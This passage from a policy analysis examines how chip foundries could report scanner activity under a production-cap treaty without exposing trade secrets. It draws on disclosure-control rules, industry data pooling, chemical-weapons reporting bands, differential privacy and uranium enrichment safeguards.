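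Hiding the field layout would not protect the foundry much, because the dose can still be estimated roughly without it. Field figures are easy to find, since ASML specifies the speed of its NXE:3400B EUV scanner for 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres. Real wafers vary, and in 2016 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries assumed 127 fields per wafer in a forecast of EUV productivity. But the fields together have to cover the wafer, so if they are smaller, there are more of them. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, and the fields at the edge hang over it. Even with no overhang, the estimated dose in the example would be 35 instead of 30.

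Power is harder to determine, but for some models a reader can derive it from the brochure. ASML specifies that the NXE:3400C, a later model, exposes at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre and at least 135 at a dose of 30. Those rates correspond to 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. If the test wafer has the usual 96 fields, the higher dose adds 8.2 joules and 5.5 seconds per wafer, so the light delivers about 1.5 watts to the wafer. Everything other than exposure takes about 10 seconds per wafer. The result is sensitive to small errors in throughput. If the machine managed 140 wafers an hour at the higher dose, the power would be 1.8 watts.

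At 1.5 watts instead of 2.3, the same declaration implies a dose of about 20. The reader therefore has to know which scanner model the factory uses, and a list of declared scanners would probably include that.

The brochure method works less well for the newer NXE:3800E. van Gerven reports that it exposes more than 220 wafers an hour at a dose of 30, or one every 16.4 seconds. The light would need 1.5 watts if it fell on the wafer for that entire time, or about 4 watts if the other steps still took 10 seconds. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* attributes the gain in speed to faster wafer stages (the moving tables that carry the wafers) and a stronger light source, so the true figure lies between 1.5 and 4 watts. The 2.3 watts in the example is plausible, because it would leave 5.6 seconds for everything else.

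An outsider couldn't calculate the exact dose from information about the light source. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the source power of this model at over 500 watts, but mirrors absorb most of that before it reaches the wafer. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law* reports that an earlier machine had 200 watts at the source and about 0.55 watts at the wafer. The same ratio would give the newer model 1.4 watts at the wafer, which is too little for its published speed. From these sources, an outsider could conclude only that the dose in the example lies between about 20 and 52.

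A rival foundry that owns the same model can measure the power on its own machine, so the companies with the most to gain from knowing the dose are also the best placed to calculate it. Even a reader who doesn't know the power can track changes in the dose. If the average exposure rose from 10.8 to 11.9 seconds while the equipment stayed the same, the dose probably rose by about 10 percent.

This method gives only an average over layers, so a scanner that prints half its wafers at a dose of 20 and half at 40 looks the same as one that prints everything at 30. Averaging protects a busy scanner with a varied workload much better than one that the factory reserves for a single difficult layer. Graphien describes reserving scanners in this way to improve overlay, which suggests that figures for individual scanners could expose the layers a foundry cares about most.

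The formula also fails when something other than light limits the scanner's speed. Chen's *NXE:3400C (EUV) throughput vs. dose* explains that the speed of the stage is the limit at low doses, and that at higher doses the stage has to slow down so that enough light can accumulate. When the stage is the limit, lowering the dose doesn't shorten the exposure, so the formula gives only an upper limit. The same is true when a factory slows its scanners to improve overlay. The light also weakens as the mirror that collects it wears, and GlobalFoundries allowed for six replacements of that mirror a year.

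Rounding offers limited protection. If the foundry rounded its exposure-hours to the nearest hundred, a reported 300 could mean anything from 250 to 350. The implied dose would still fall between 25 and 35, and a year of such reports would narrow that range further. It is safer not to give the same reader both totals.

### Two more revealing ratios

Dividing wafer passes by completed wafers gives the average number of passes per finished wafer. For example, a plant that declares 1.68 million passes and 20,000 completed wafers has a ratio of 84. An inspector would want this ratio because a sudden rise could mean that wafers are leaving the line before the final count, but a competitor could also use it to estimate how many layers the process has.

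If the competitor already knows from taking chips apart that the process needs 80 passes, it could attribute the remaining four to rework and estimate a rework rate of about 5 percent. Rework means stripping a badly printed layer off the wafer and printing it again. Factories do this when the overlay measurement is poor, so the rework rate gives some indication of how well the foundry controls overlay. The estimate is unreliable, because test wafers and discarded wafers also raise the ratio. So does a production ramp, when many wafers have passed through the scanners but few have reached the end of the line. A competitor learns less about a plant that runs several processes, because the ratio blends them.

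In the running example, dividing exposure-hours by calendar time gives 42 percent, which understates how busy the scanner is. If the scanner is an NXE:3800E, it takes 16.4 seconds per wafer at full speed but exposes the wafer for only 10.8 of those seconds, so it can expose wafers for at most about 66 percent of the month. Relative to that maximum, it ran at about 63 percent of capacity, which agrees with an estimate from wafer passes alone.

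If maintenance and faults took the machine out of service for a quarter of the month, as the 2019 average suggests, the 63 percent figure means it was busy for 84 percent of the time it could have worked. A customer who demanded a discount because of the lower figure would have overestimated the machine's spare capacity. Investors already get vague information about utilisation. ASML's *Annual Report 2024* attributed part of the growth in its service revenue to higher utilisation at "certain customers", without naming them.

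### Making two factories count alike

Experience with a similar measure suggests that a wafer pass needs an explicit definition. Chip factories track "moves", roughly the number of process steps that their wafers complete. Robinson (2025), in *FabTime Newsletter*, a trade publication on factory performance, observes that every factory seems to define moves differently, even though all of them treat it as a core measure. Robinson doubts that they will change their definitions and proposes an extra count for comparisons. A treaty should likewise leave each factory's internal statistics alone and add a single count with its own rules.

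A workable definition of a pass is a scanner loading a wafer, exposing at least one field and unloading it. The purpose of the wafer shouldn't matter.

| Event at the scanner | Count it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A product wafer receives a layer | Yes | The ordinary case |
| The factory strips a layer and prints it again | Yes | It could otherwise pass off extra production as rework |
| A test wafer receives a pattern | Yes | Same risk of false labels |
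| The factory reuses one test wafer every day | Yes, each time | The scanner does the same work |
| A service engineer exposes a wafer after a repair | Yes, labelled as maintenance | Inspectors need the label during a production halt |
| The scanner loads a wafer and rejects it before exposure | No | It printed nothing |

The rule on counting rework noticeably changes the declared total. If two plants each finish 10,000 wafers with 80 layers and a rework rate of 5 percent, a plant that counts repeated exposures declares 840,000 passes, while one that doesn't declares 800,000. The difference of 40,000 passes is enough to make 500 wafers. At a rework rate of 30 percent, which Graphien uses to illustrate why factories try to avoid rework, the difference would be six times as large.

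Test wafers are harder to verify because nobody seems to have published a normal figure. When a reader of *FabTime Newsletter* asked for the industry's usual ratio of test wafers to wafers for sale, Robinson (2024) had no number and asked other readers for data. If a treaty exempted test wafers and a factory claimed that 15 percent of its passes were tests, inspectors would have no benchmark to judge the claim against. Counting every pass removes the incentive to relabel production wafers as tests, and also makes it harder for a competitor to calculate the factory's rework rate.

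Foundries could fairly object that experiments would use up part of their production allowance, since a plant developing a new process might run a great many test wafers. Setting a somewhat higher limit for such a plant would be better than excluding test wafers from the total, because inspectors cannot check which wafers are tests.

Measures based on time need even more care. The SEMI standard E10 divides a machine's time into six non-overlapping states: productive time, standby, engineering, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and non-scheduled time. The standard helps with maintenance runs because it counts engineers' experiments as engineering time only if the machine was fit for production. Robinson points out in *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* that the time otherwise counts as downtime, even if engineers were working on the machine.

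Even if factories use the same agreed states, they can calculate different percentages. Robinson lists four formulas for availability, which differ in whether they credit engineering time and whether they leave out non-scheduled time. Suppose that in a 720-hour month a scanner is productive for 455 hours, on standby for 85, used for engineering for 40, down for 110 and non-scheduled for 30. Its availability is between 75 and 84 percent, depending on the formula. Utilisation also has several definitions, each dividing productive time by a different total, according to INFICON's *A New Metric for the Functional Utilization that Drives Cycle Time*. If a treaty requires time reporting at all, it should require the hours in each state, and the inspectorate should calculate the percentages.

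### A minimal set for each treaty aim

For a production cap, the factory should declare its scanners and one total of wafer passes for the whole plant, including rework and tests. Inspectors can divide that total by the smallest plausible number of passes per wafer to find the most wafers the plant could have finished. For a plant that finished 20,000 wafers using 1.68 million passes, a minimum of 75 passes per wafer gives an upper limit of 22,400, which is close enough if the cap has some margin. The parties would have to revise the minimum when a factory moved from multi-patterning to EUV, since each wafer would then need fewer passes. The factory could report a yes-or-no statement instead of the total if inspectors could test that statement against hidden records.

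For a production halt, the factory should state for each scanner that it exposed no product wafers, and report the number of maintenance passes. This reveals almost no commercial information, because there is no production. Powered-on hours are worth adding only for machines that the owner claims to have switched off. Some factories already keep idle machines in what Robinson calls a "soft idle" state, ready to run after a few qualification checks. A scanner in this state could comply with the halt and return to production within days, so the factory would have to make these declarations frequently.

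Tracking declared output needs the most data, because the inspectorate has to connect scanner activity to finished chips. The factory should declare its completed wafers to all parties but its wafer passes only to the inspectorate, which could then monitor the ratio of passes to completed wafers for signs of diversion without revealing it to competitors. The factory should not declare exposure-hours for any of the three aims. Inspectors who want them as a cross-check could ask only whether the average exposure per pass falls within a wide agreed range, say 5 to 20 seconds. That would detect a grossly false pass count while revealing little about the dose.

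## Combining figures so that no single firm can be read off

A plant's monthly total of wafer passes already combines every scanner's passes over the whole month, so a reader can't see which machine prints the hardest layers or whether production stopped for a week. A treaty could also combine figures across plants, companies or longer periods. Each step would give the foundry more protection but make a violation harder to find.

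| Combine over | What readers can no longer see | What the inspectorate loses if it gets only the total |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners in one plant | The workload of a single machine | A figure to compare with that machine's counter |
| Plants of one company | The ramp at a new plant | Which plant to visit |
| Companies | Each company's output and spare capacity | Who exceeded a limit |
| Months | Product launches and short slumps | Early warning |

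When reports are less frequent, more wafers can be finished before anyone sees a figure. A plant that finishes 20,000 a month and reports once a year could finish 240,000 between reports.

One compromise is to give the inspectorate a monthly total for each plant and publish only a broader total. Other states could then follow worldwide output without learning how much each foundry makes. Whether this works depends on how many foundries contribute to the published total and how unequal their outputs are.

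### Tests for a safe total

National statistics offices also have to prevent readers from working out a single firm's figures when they publish totals for an industry. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests that European offices use. The usual worry is that a competitor could work out another firm's figure, because it knows its own contribution to the total and has a fair idea of which other firms are included.

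The simplest test is a minimum number of contributors, normally three. If only one firm contributes, the total is that firm's figure. If two firms contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

Three contributors may not be enough if one of them is much larger than the rest. Suppose three foundries account for 85, 10 and 5 percent of a published total. The second foundry can subtract its own 10 percent and learn that the largest accounts for at most 90 percent, which is only 5.9 percent above the true figure. If it also knows that the third foundry has capacity for no more than 5 percent, it can conclude that the largest accounts for between 85 and 90 percent.

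Two further tests address this. The dominance rule treats a total as unsafe if the $n$ largest firms contribute more than $k$ percent of it. With $n = 1$ and $k = 90$, the invented total passes, because the leader has only 85 percent. With $n = 2$ it fails, because the top two firms have 95 percent. The p-percent rule tests the subtraction directly. If the total is $X$ and the two largest contributions are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the total is unsafe when

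$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

The left side is the smaller firms' combined contribution, which is also the error in the second firm's estimate of the leader's figure. In the invented case it is 5. A 10 percent rule requires at least 8.5, so the total fails, but it would pass a 5 percent rule, which requires only 4.25. The chapter *Magnitude tabular data* in the same handbook recommends the p-percent rule over the two-firm dominance rule, which withholds some totals unnecessarily.

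The handbook also says it is essential to keep the value of $p$ secret. Suppose three firms have shares of 80, 11 and 9, which pass a 10 percent rule. The second firm would normally conclude that the leader has at most 89. But if it knows that the office applies a 10 percent rule, it also knows that the third firm has at least a tenth as much as the leader, so the leader can have at most 80.9. Secrecy is awkward for a treaty, because states would want to agree on the rule and check that the inspectorate applies it. They could avoid the problem by deciding in advance which totals to publish, so that the fact that a total was published reveals nothing new.

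Competitors often know more than their own figures. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), a commercial database, covers more than 1,600 chip factories line by line. An extension of the p-percent rule accounts for this by assuming the second firm can estimate the smaller firms' combined contribution to within $q$ percent. The total is then unsafe if that contribution is less than $p/q$ times the leader's. For example, shares of 60, 22 and 18 percent easily pass the ordinary 10 percent rule. But if the second firm can estimate the third's contribution to within 20 percent, the total is safe only if the third's share is at least 30 percent.

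Statisticians also have to decide what counts as one contributor. Three plants with the same owner count as one, so a total for TSMC's five-nanometre plants would fail even the simplest test. A treaty would need to group plants by host state as well, because a government that sees the declarations of all its own factories can subtract them from the total. If only two states contribute, each can calculate the other's combined figure exactly, however many companies are involved.

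### What this means for leading-edge chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips in AI hardware, a share so large that a safe total is practically impossible. Under a 10 percent rule, the firms outside the top two would need at least 9 percent of the total between them, which leaves the second-largest firm at most 1 percent. Since none of the smaller firms could exceed that share, there would have to be at least ten producers besides TSMC. There are only a few, including Samsung, Intel and SMIC.

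A broader total would be safe but not very useful. According to Knometa (2022), a market research firm, Samsung had 19 percent of the world's wafer capacity at the end of 2021, 44 percent more than TSMC in second place. That puts TSMC at about 13 percent and leaves 68 percent for everyone else, far more than any p-percent rule would require. But this total includes memory chips and older products, so AI chip production could double without anyone noticing.

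Statistics offices can publish an unsafe total if the firms at risk consent. If the leader consents in the case with shares of 85, 10 and 5, the office then tests whether the leader could use the total to estimate the second firm's figure too closely. The leader subtracts its own 85 and gets 15, which is 50 percent above the second firm's true figure of 10, so the total passes. A treaty could therefore allow total leading-edge output to be published if TSMC consented, or if Taiwan required it to. Otherwise, the total should go only to the inspectorate.

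### How the chip industry pools its own figures

Chip companies already share sales data through intermediaries. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation, publishes monthly sales figures. According to WSTS's *Information Management*, members send their revenue to appointed agents that work to the standards of certified public accountants. The agents combine the figures for each region and pass the regional results to a worldwide agent, which adds them up and includes estimates for companies that don't take part. WSTS itself never receives an individual member's revenue.

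SEMI runs similar programmes for companies that supply equipment and materials to chipmakers. SEMI says participants send their data to DMA Financial Services, an independent firm that checks it and gives SEMI only summary reports. In return, participants receive the finished report. The equipment programme covers 22 categories every month and doesn't track suppliers' market shares. Most of SEMI's programmes cover more than 80 percent of the industry, according to SEMI. A separate category for EUV scanners would reveal ASML's own figures, because ASML would be the only contributor.

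In both schemes the companies trust an outsider to add up their figures, although a cryptographic calculation could do the same job. DMA's accuracy checks may catch mistakes, but the figures still come from the companies. When another financial firm, David Powell, compiled the data, it did so "without audit", and neither it nor SEMI took responsibility for their accuracy (SEMI, 2012). That is reasonable for market research, since a company that lies about its sales gains little and spoils a report that it uses itself. A foundry close to a production cap would have a much stronger reason to lie. A treaty could use the same reporting route, but inspectors would have to check each plant's figure before anyone added it to a total.

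### The end of the SICAS capacity reports

The nearest thing to a pooled scanner report was the Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics programme (SICAS), which published the industry's capacity and wafer starts every quarter. Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS 4Q10 data* (2011) shows that at the end of 2010, members could start 2.03 million wafers a week for integrated circuits and started 1.89 million, or 93 percent. The report broke these figures down by process generation and wafer size. It also listed foundries separately; they accounted for about 23 percent of wafer starts and were running at nearly 98 percent of capacity.

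TSMC, its Taiwanese rival UMC and the memory maker Nanya left SICAS in 2011. EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) quotes the two foundries' reasons. TSMC said it regarded detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process generation, as trade secrets. UMC left after TSMC because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry still taking part, and the results would have reflected "a data pool of one". SICAS covered 88 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity when it began publishing in the 1990s, 70 percent before the Taiwanese companies left and 57 percent afterwards. Its final report covered the last quarter of 2011.

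A 10 percent rule has to use members' shares rather than market shares, because only members contribute to a total. By market share, the foundry total looked safe. TSMC had 47.1 percent of foundry sales in 2010 and UMC 13.5 percent, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor Foundry Market Grew Just 5.1 Percent in 2011*. If wafer starts followed sales, other foundries made up 39.4 percent of the market, and the rule would have required only 4.7 percent, a tenth of TSMC's share. The remaining members also become more exposed each time a member leaves, as happened to UMC.

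TSMC objected to the detail and continued to publish general information about utilisation by plant and quarter, so it might accept a total of wafer passes for each plant more readily than one for each process. The distinction disappears if a plant runs only one process, which is more likely at the leading edge.

AMD left WSTS in late 2011, and its larger rival Intel followed early the next year. EE Times' *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS* put Intel's share of microprocessor sales at more than 80 percent, and an analyst estimated that the two companies together had about 90 percent. Neither gave much explanation, though some analysts thought Intel saw no value in the data once AMD had gone. Cost was probably not the reason, since AMD's membership would have been $1,700 a year. Semico Research listed Qualcomm, Broadcom, Apple and Altera as other non-participants, and calculated that these six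 companies earned more than a quarter of the world's chip revenue.

WSTS had solved a similar problem by broadening its categories. According to EE Times' *SIA committed to data programs, says chief*, Xilinx and Altera together once held more than 90 percent of the market for programmable logic chips. In 2004 WSTS merged that category with another type of logic chip to address the two companies' concerns. An analyst suggested doing the same to bring Intel back. Broader categories work for a market report, but a treaty's cap on AI chips can't be monitored if those chips are counted together with washing-machine controllers.

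These cases suggest that a voluntary scheme is likely to lose the firms that matter most, because the largest firms are the easiest to identify in a total. WSTS can estimate the sales of a company that leaves, but an estimate would be no use for checking treaty compliance. Reporting would therefore have to be compulsory. But the handbook warns that a company whose figures are exposed may submit false data if it isn't allowed to refuse, so compulsory reporting does not make confidentiality less important. A leading chip-producing state that stayed outside the treaty would cause the same problem as TSMC's departure from SICAS, and no domestic law could fix it.

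### Subtracting one report from another

A total that is safe to publish on its own may not be safe to publish alongside other totals. If a report gives output for a whole industry and for each of its branches but one, readers can work out the missing branch's output by subtraction. Statisticians therefore often withhold a second figure, harmless on its own, to protect the first.

Published totals can reveal the range in which a withheld figure must lie. In an example from the handbook, adapted to scanners, state A declares 7 million passes and state B declares 3 million. Of the combined 10 million, EUV machines account for 6 million and older machines for 4 million. Nobody publishes how many passes each state made on each type of machine. But state B can't have made more than 3 million EUV passes, so state A must have made between 3 and 6 million. If state A has only one foundry with EUV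 machines, that is the range for the company's EUV passes.

Withholding figures also removes much of the data from publication. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2026) examines a large American census of jobs and wages, in which the government withholds about 60 percent of roughly 3.6 million statistics. Even the withheld figures aren't fully safe, because individual states may publish their own tables from the same records. A reader could combine one state's tables with the national ones to uncover another state's figures. Under a scanner treaty, a national industry ministry could unintentionally expose another country's foundry figures in the same way, so the parties would need to agree on what each government may publish separately.

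Comparing successive reports can also expose a single firm's figures. If a group of plants declares 8 million passes in May and 8.9 million in June, after one new plant has joined, a reader will guess that the new plant accounts for most of the difference. Departures reveal information too. When the Taiwanese companies left SICAS, a reader could estimate their combined capacity from the drop in the totals.

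Averaging over several months gives less protection when the periods overlap. SEMI used to publish equipment sales as a three-month average, which was $1,176.7 million for November 2011 and $1,315.9 million for December. Both averages include October and November, so tripling the difference between them shows that December's sales were about $418 million higher than September's. A reader who learned September's figure from another source could calculate December's, then March's, and so on. A scanner report should use non-overlapping quarters.

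### Matching totals with public data

Foundries' own announcements can make an otherwise safe total less safe. According to Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011), after TSMC and UMC left SICAS, an analyst added the wafer capacity from their quarterly financial reports to the SICAS totals, making the totals more comparable with earlier quarters. While the two companies were still members, a reader could have subtracted those figures from the totals to find the other foundries' combined capacity.

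Suppose the inspectorate published a quarterly total of completed wafers for TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Anyone could subtract the shipments that TSMC publishes, and Samsung could then subtract its own wafers to find Intel's. The total has three contributors but protects Intel no better than a total with two. The handbook describes an extreme version, in which 99 of 100 firms are listed on the stock market and publish their figures, so the last firm has no protection. The handbook says statisticians probably can't plan for every such case, but under a treaty covering a few dozen plants, the inspectorate could examine the cases one by one.

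The subtraction is less precise in practice. *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (Design & Reuse, 2014) divides TSMC's and UMC's published shipments by their published capacity and gets more than 100 percent in some quarters, probably because the two figures differ in definition and timing. An error of a few percent in TSMC's output could be larger than a small competitor's entire production. Readers also can't infer much about any one process from TSMC's company-wide shipments, but the press publishes estimates. In June 2026, TrendForce relayed an estimate that TSMC's monthly wafer starts for 28-nanometre chips had fallen from about 200,000 earlier in the year to 150,000. Such estimates may be wrong, but readers could use a treaty report to confirm or correct them.

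### Reporting in bands

A factory could also declare a range instead of an exact figure, as chemical plants have done for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention divides the chemicals it controls into three schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1, and also covers many ordinary organic chemicals outside the schedules. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the ranges for these unscheduled chemicals, with a separate scale for those that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists gives the ranges for Schedule 3.

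| Chemicals | Bands for annual production, in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Schedule 3 | 30–200; 200–1,000; 1,000–10,000; 10,000–100,000; above 100,000 |
| Unscheduled, with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Under 200; 200–1,000; 1,000–10,000; above 10,000 |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | Under 1,000; 1,000–10,000; above 10,000 |

The band edge is set at 200 tonnes so that the inspectorate can tell from a declared band whether it may inspect a plant, without learning the plant's exact output. *Thresholds*, from India's chemical weapons authority (NACWC), lists 200 tonnes a year as the level above which Schedule 3 plants become open to inspection, and the same threshold applies to plants in the second row. Other member states can ask for the lists of unscheduled plants, so the bands also keep companies' exact output from foreign governments.

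The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about Schedule 1 chemicals. No state may hold more than one tonne of them in total, and the text published by the OPCW, which enforces the convention, requires states to declare the quantities they produce, consume and store. Bands are adequate when inspectors only need to know which plants deserve attention, but they are too imprecise to enforce a limit on a total.

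A production cap on chips is closer to the second case. With bands as wide as the chemical ones, a plant that performs 1.68 million passes a month would declare between 1 and 10 million. It could increase its output almost sixfold and still make the same declaration. Narrower bands would help, but the uncertainty grows when plants' declarations are added together. If four plants each declare between 1 and 2 million passes, the total is between 4 and 8 million, so inspectors couldn't tell whether the country had respected a cap of 6 million.

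Bands would work better for informing other states, while the inspectorate receives exact figures. One band edge should match any limit on a single plant. The parties should also report bands infrequently, perhaps once a year as chemical plants do. If a plant moved from one band to the next between two monthly reports, a reader could infer that its output was close to the edge.

### Adding random noise

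Differential privacy is a more mathematical way to make a figure less precise. The publisher adds a random number to the true figure, and the method limits how much any reader can learn about a chosen secret. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are two sets of records that differ only in that secret, the published result $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) \in S]$$

for every set of possible results $S$. A smaller privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. For a simple count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale equal to the largest change the secret could make to the count, divided by $\varepsilon$. The noise exceeds three times its scale only about 5 percent of the time.

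With $\varepsilon = 1$, the foundry in the running example could hide whether one lot of 25 wafers went through its scanner by adding noise with a scale of 25. The published figure would rarely differ from the true 100,000 passes by more than 75, which is too little to matter to inspectors. But few competitors care about a single lot. A customer with 400 lots accounts for 10,000 passes, and noise with a scale of 25 would not hide the loss of its business.

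Hiding a monthly swing of 10,000 passes requires noise with a scale of 10,000. The published figure would then be wrong by more than 30,000 about 5 percent of the time. If the limit is 100,000 and the scanner performs 110,000 passes, the published figure has an 18 percent chance of being at or below the limit. A plant exactly at the limit has the same chance of appearing to exceed it by 10 percent or more. The privacy guarantee prevents any single report from changing the relative odds of these two cases by more than a factor of 2.7. Noise that hides a 10 percent swing in business also hides a 10 percent violation, because both change the same number by the same amount.

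Inspectors could average 12 monthly reports, which would reduce the typical error from about 14,000 passes to about 4,000, and a persistent violation of 10 percent would begin to show. But a competitor could do the same. For a secret that affects every month, such as a customer's regular order, the privacy parameters of the 12 reports add up to 12, and the protection becomes negligible.

Webb and colleagues found the same difficulty in business statistics, where a few very large employers dominate the totals. Disneyland Resort, for example, has about 36,000 employees in one Californian county. Adding enough noise to hide whether the resort exists would make the county's figures meaningless, and its existence is already public. Their alternative hides each employer's exact figure within a range. The range grows with the square root of the figure, so small firms get more protection relative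 to their size. In their example setting, Disneyland's range is about 190 employees either way. In tests on real employment data, the figures for all but the smallest groups were within 3 percent of the true value.

The same setting would give a scanner with 100,000 passes a range of about 316 either way, or roughly a dozen lots. That would hide a small experimental order without hindering inspectors, but it wouldn't hide a new production ramp or a large customer. Widening the range enough to hide those would bring back the original problem.

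Noise may be more useful for a published total that fails the p-percent rule. *Designing formally private mechanisms for the p% rule* (2020) points out that the rule can identify a risky total but not treat it, and looks for a way to protect such totals by adding noise. In the case with shares of 85, 10 and 5, keeping the leader's figure uncertain by 10 percent makes the total uncertain by about 8.5 percent. Other states could still see whether worldwide output had doubled, but they couldn't use the total to enforce a cap with a margin of 5 percent.

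The inspectorate should add this noise after checking the exact figures. If a foundry added the noise before declaring its figures, it could generate several random numbers and pick the one that suited it, or blame an unlucky draw when inspectors found a discrepancy.

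## Filtering machine data before it leaves the plant

The inspectorate needs exact figures before it can combine or blur them, and those figures come from scanner logs that also hold dose and overlay. A filter therefore has to pick the wafer passes out of the log and keep the rest inside the factory. The closest working precedent comes from uranium enrichment plants, where operators and inspectors have long argued over a similar stream of machine data. One large French plant has had an arrangement in routine use since 2020.

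### Why a cylinder's weight is sensitive

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors depend on. An enrichment plant raises that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, which separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. The gas flows out of steel cylinders at feed stations, through linked groups of centrifuges called cascades, and into two other sets of cylinders, one for the enriched product and one for the depleted remainder, known as tails.

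The same centrifuges can make material for weapons. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) lists three kinds of cheating that inspectors try to detect: diverting declared uranium, enriching undeclared uranium, and enriching uranium beyond the declared level.

Most modern plants weigh the cylinders continuously with load cells, which are sensors that turn a weight into an electrical signal. Operators use the readings to control the process. Inspectors want them because whatever leaves the feed cylinders should reappear as product and tails. If $f$, $p$ and $t$ are the masses of feed, product and tails that have moved since the last reading, the imbalance

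$$x = f - p - t$$

should stay close to zero.

Delbeke, Howell and colleagues (2008), in *The Real Time Mass Evaluation System*, simulated an operator who reduces the feed to a centrifuge cascade to get more highly enriched product. The two ends of the cascade respond at different speeds, so the imbalance grows for a while and then mostly disappears. Inspectors who compared only the weights from before and after the change would see almost nothing, while frequent readings would expose it. But the size and shape of this imbalance depend on how the centrifuges and cascades behave, which is what the operator wants to hide. The load cells are outside the hall that houses the centrifuges, and Delbeke and colleagues considered readings from there a good compromise.

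### How often inspectors need a reading

The simplest filter passes on one reading every few hours and drops the rest. In *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data*, Garner and Whitaker calculated how far apart the readings could be before the accounts stopped making sense. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. Their imaginary plant emptied 780 feed cylinders a year and filled 720 product cylinders and 649 tails cylinders. Emptying a feed cylinder took about three and a half days, and the time for each task varied. For example, technicians usually needed an hour and a half to connect the hoses, but sometimes 45 minutes or four hours.

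In the model, inspectors treat the first reading from a cylinder as its starting weight and the last as its final weight. If the first reading arrives after the gas has begun to flow, the starting weight is wrong. With one reading a day, the average error was 433 kilograms for a feed cylinder that held nearly 12 tonnes. The table shows how much uranium-235 the errors left unaccounted for over a year.

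| Time between readings | Unexplained uranium-235, hoses add no weight (kg) | Same, hoses add 7 kg to the reading (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3,563 | 8,309 |
| 12 hours | 562 | 1,493 |
| 6 hours | 185 | 667 |
| 4 hours | 83 | 310 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 27 |
| 1 hour | 0 | −6 |

The IAEA treats 75 kilograms of uranium-235 as a significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. Readings every three hours left 37 kilograms unexplained if the hoses added no weight, so Garner and Whitaker concluded that the interval should be three hours or less. Heavy hoses spoil the result when they happen to be attached for only one of a cylinder's first and last readings. The small total from hourly readings is partly luck, because errors of 77 kilograms in feed and 77 kilograms in product cancel out.

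One proposal for uranium enrichment plants is to take an extra reading whenever someone opens or closes the station door. A few well-timed readings could then replace many regular ones, which would also protect the operator. In the same study, product and tails stations could manage with a reading every six hours, while feed stations might need one every two hours.

The simulation covers accounting errors at an honestly run plant. Garner and Whitaker say they did not analyse an operator who deliberately hides a diversion among the errors. They show how far apart the readings can be and still serve the accounts, but they did not estimate what each interval would reveal about the centrifuges. Their work therefore does not establish how far apart the readings must be to protect the operator's secrets.

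### Turning readings into events

An event filter takes in every reading but reports only events, such as "one cylinder filled". *Results of Continuous Load Cell Monitoring Field Trial for UF6 Withdrawals* (2010) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried one in 2009 on data from the Portsmouth plant in Ohio. For six months, the researchers continuously monitored two scales while cylinders filled, and their software highlighted the readings that marked significant operations. The aim was to let inspectors compare declared activities with measurements made between their visits.

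The trial is useful evidence that such software can run on readings from an industrial site, but weaker evidence about secrecy. Portsmouth was a gaseous diffusion plant, which used an older technology without centrifuges, and the researchers collected the full stream of readings to test the filter. The trial also covered only two scales, far fewer than a large centrifuge plant has.

A later Oak Ridge system, described in *Developing Load Cell Monitoring on the Mock UF6 Feed and Withdrawal System* (Snow, Garner and Whitaker, 2013), shows how the rules can work. It monitored a model plant that pumped water between tanks. The software used each reading to classify a station as vacant or as holding an empty, filling or full tank. Each of these four states had upper and lower limits for the weight and for its rate of change. At a tails station, "filling" meant a weight of 0.5 to 200 kilograms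 that rose by 0.009 to 0.075 kilograms a second. A normal cycle ran from vacant to empty, filling, full and back to vacant. The software counted the cycles, calculated the mass moved in each, and warned if the states came in the wrong order.

An event filter can miss whatever its rules don't anticipate. Under the limits above, a tank that weighed 40 kilograms and gained less than about 32 kilograms an hour would count as empty. If the operator removed it at that point, the software would still give a warning, because the tank had skipped two states. But an operator who knows the limits can look for a sequence that triggers no warning. Tighter rules would leave fewer such sequences but would give inspectors more false alarms. Another Oak Ridge paper, *Integrating UF6 Cylinder RF Tracking With Continuous Load Cell Monitoring*, proposes combining the weights with radio tags on the cylinders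 so that software can screen out innocent events more reliably.

### The arrangement at Georges Besse II

Georges Besse II, in southern France, is one of the world's largest centrifuge plants. The French company Orano operates it with centrifuges from Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), so the inspection system had to protect both firms' secrets. Inspections of a foundry that runs ASML's scanners would similarly have to protect both the foundry's secrets and ASML's.

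*The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues) describes a system that the operator, the French authorities, the IAEA and Euratom (the European Union's nuclear inspectorate) worked out from 2008 onwards. Inspectors receive a weight from Orano's equipment every 10 minutes instead of reading the load cells directly. The parties chose this interval to avoid revealing commercial information or details of the centrifuge technology. Inspectors also receive enrichment measurements from the plant's mass spectrometers and precise weights from the scales that handle cylinders entering and leaving the process.

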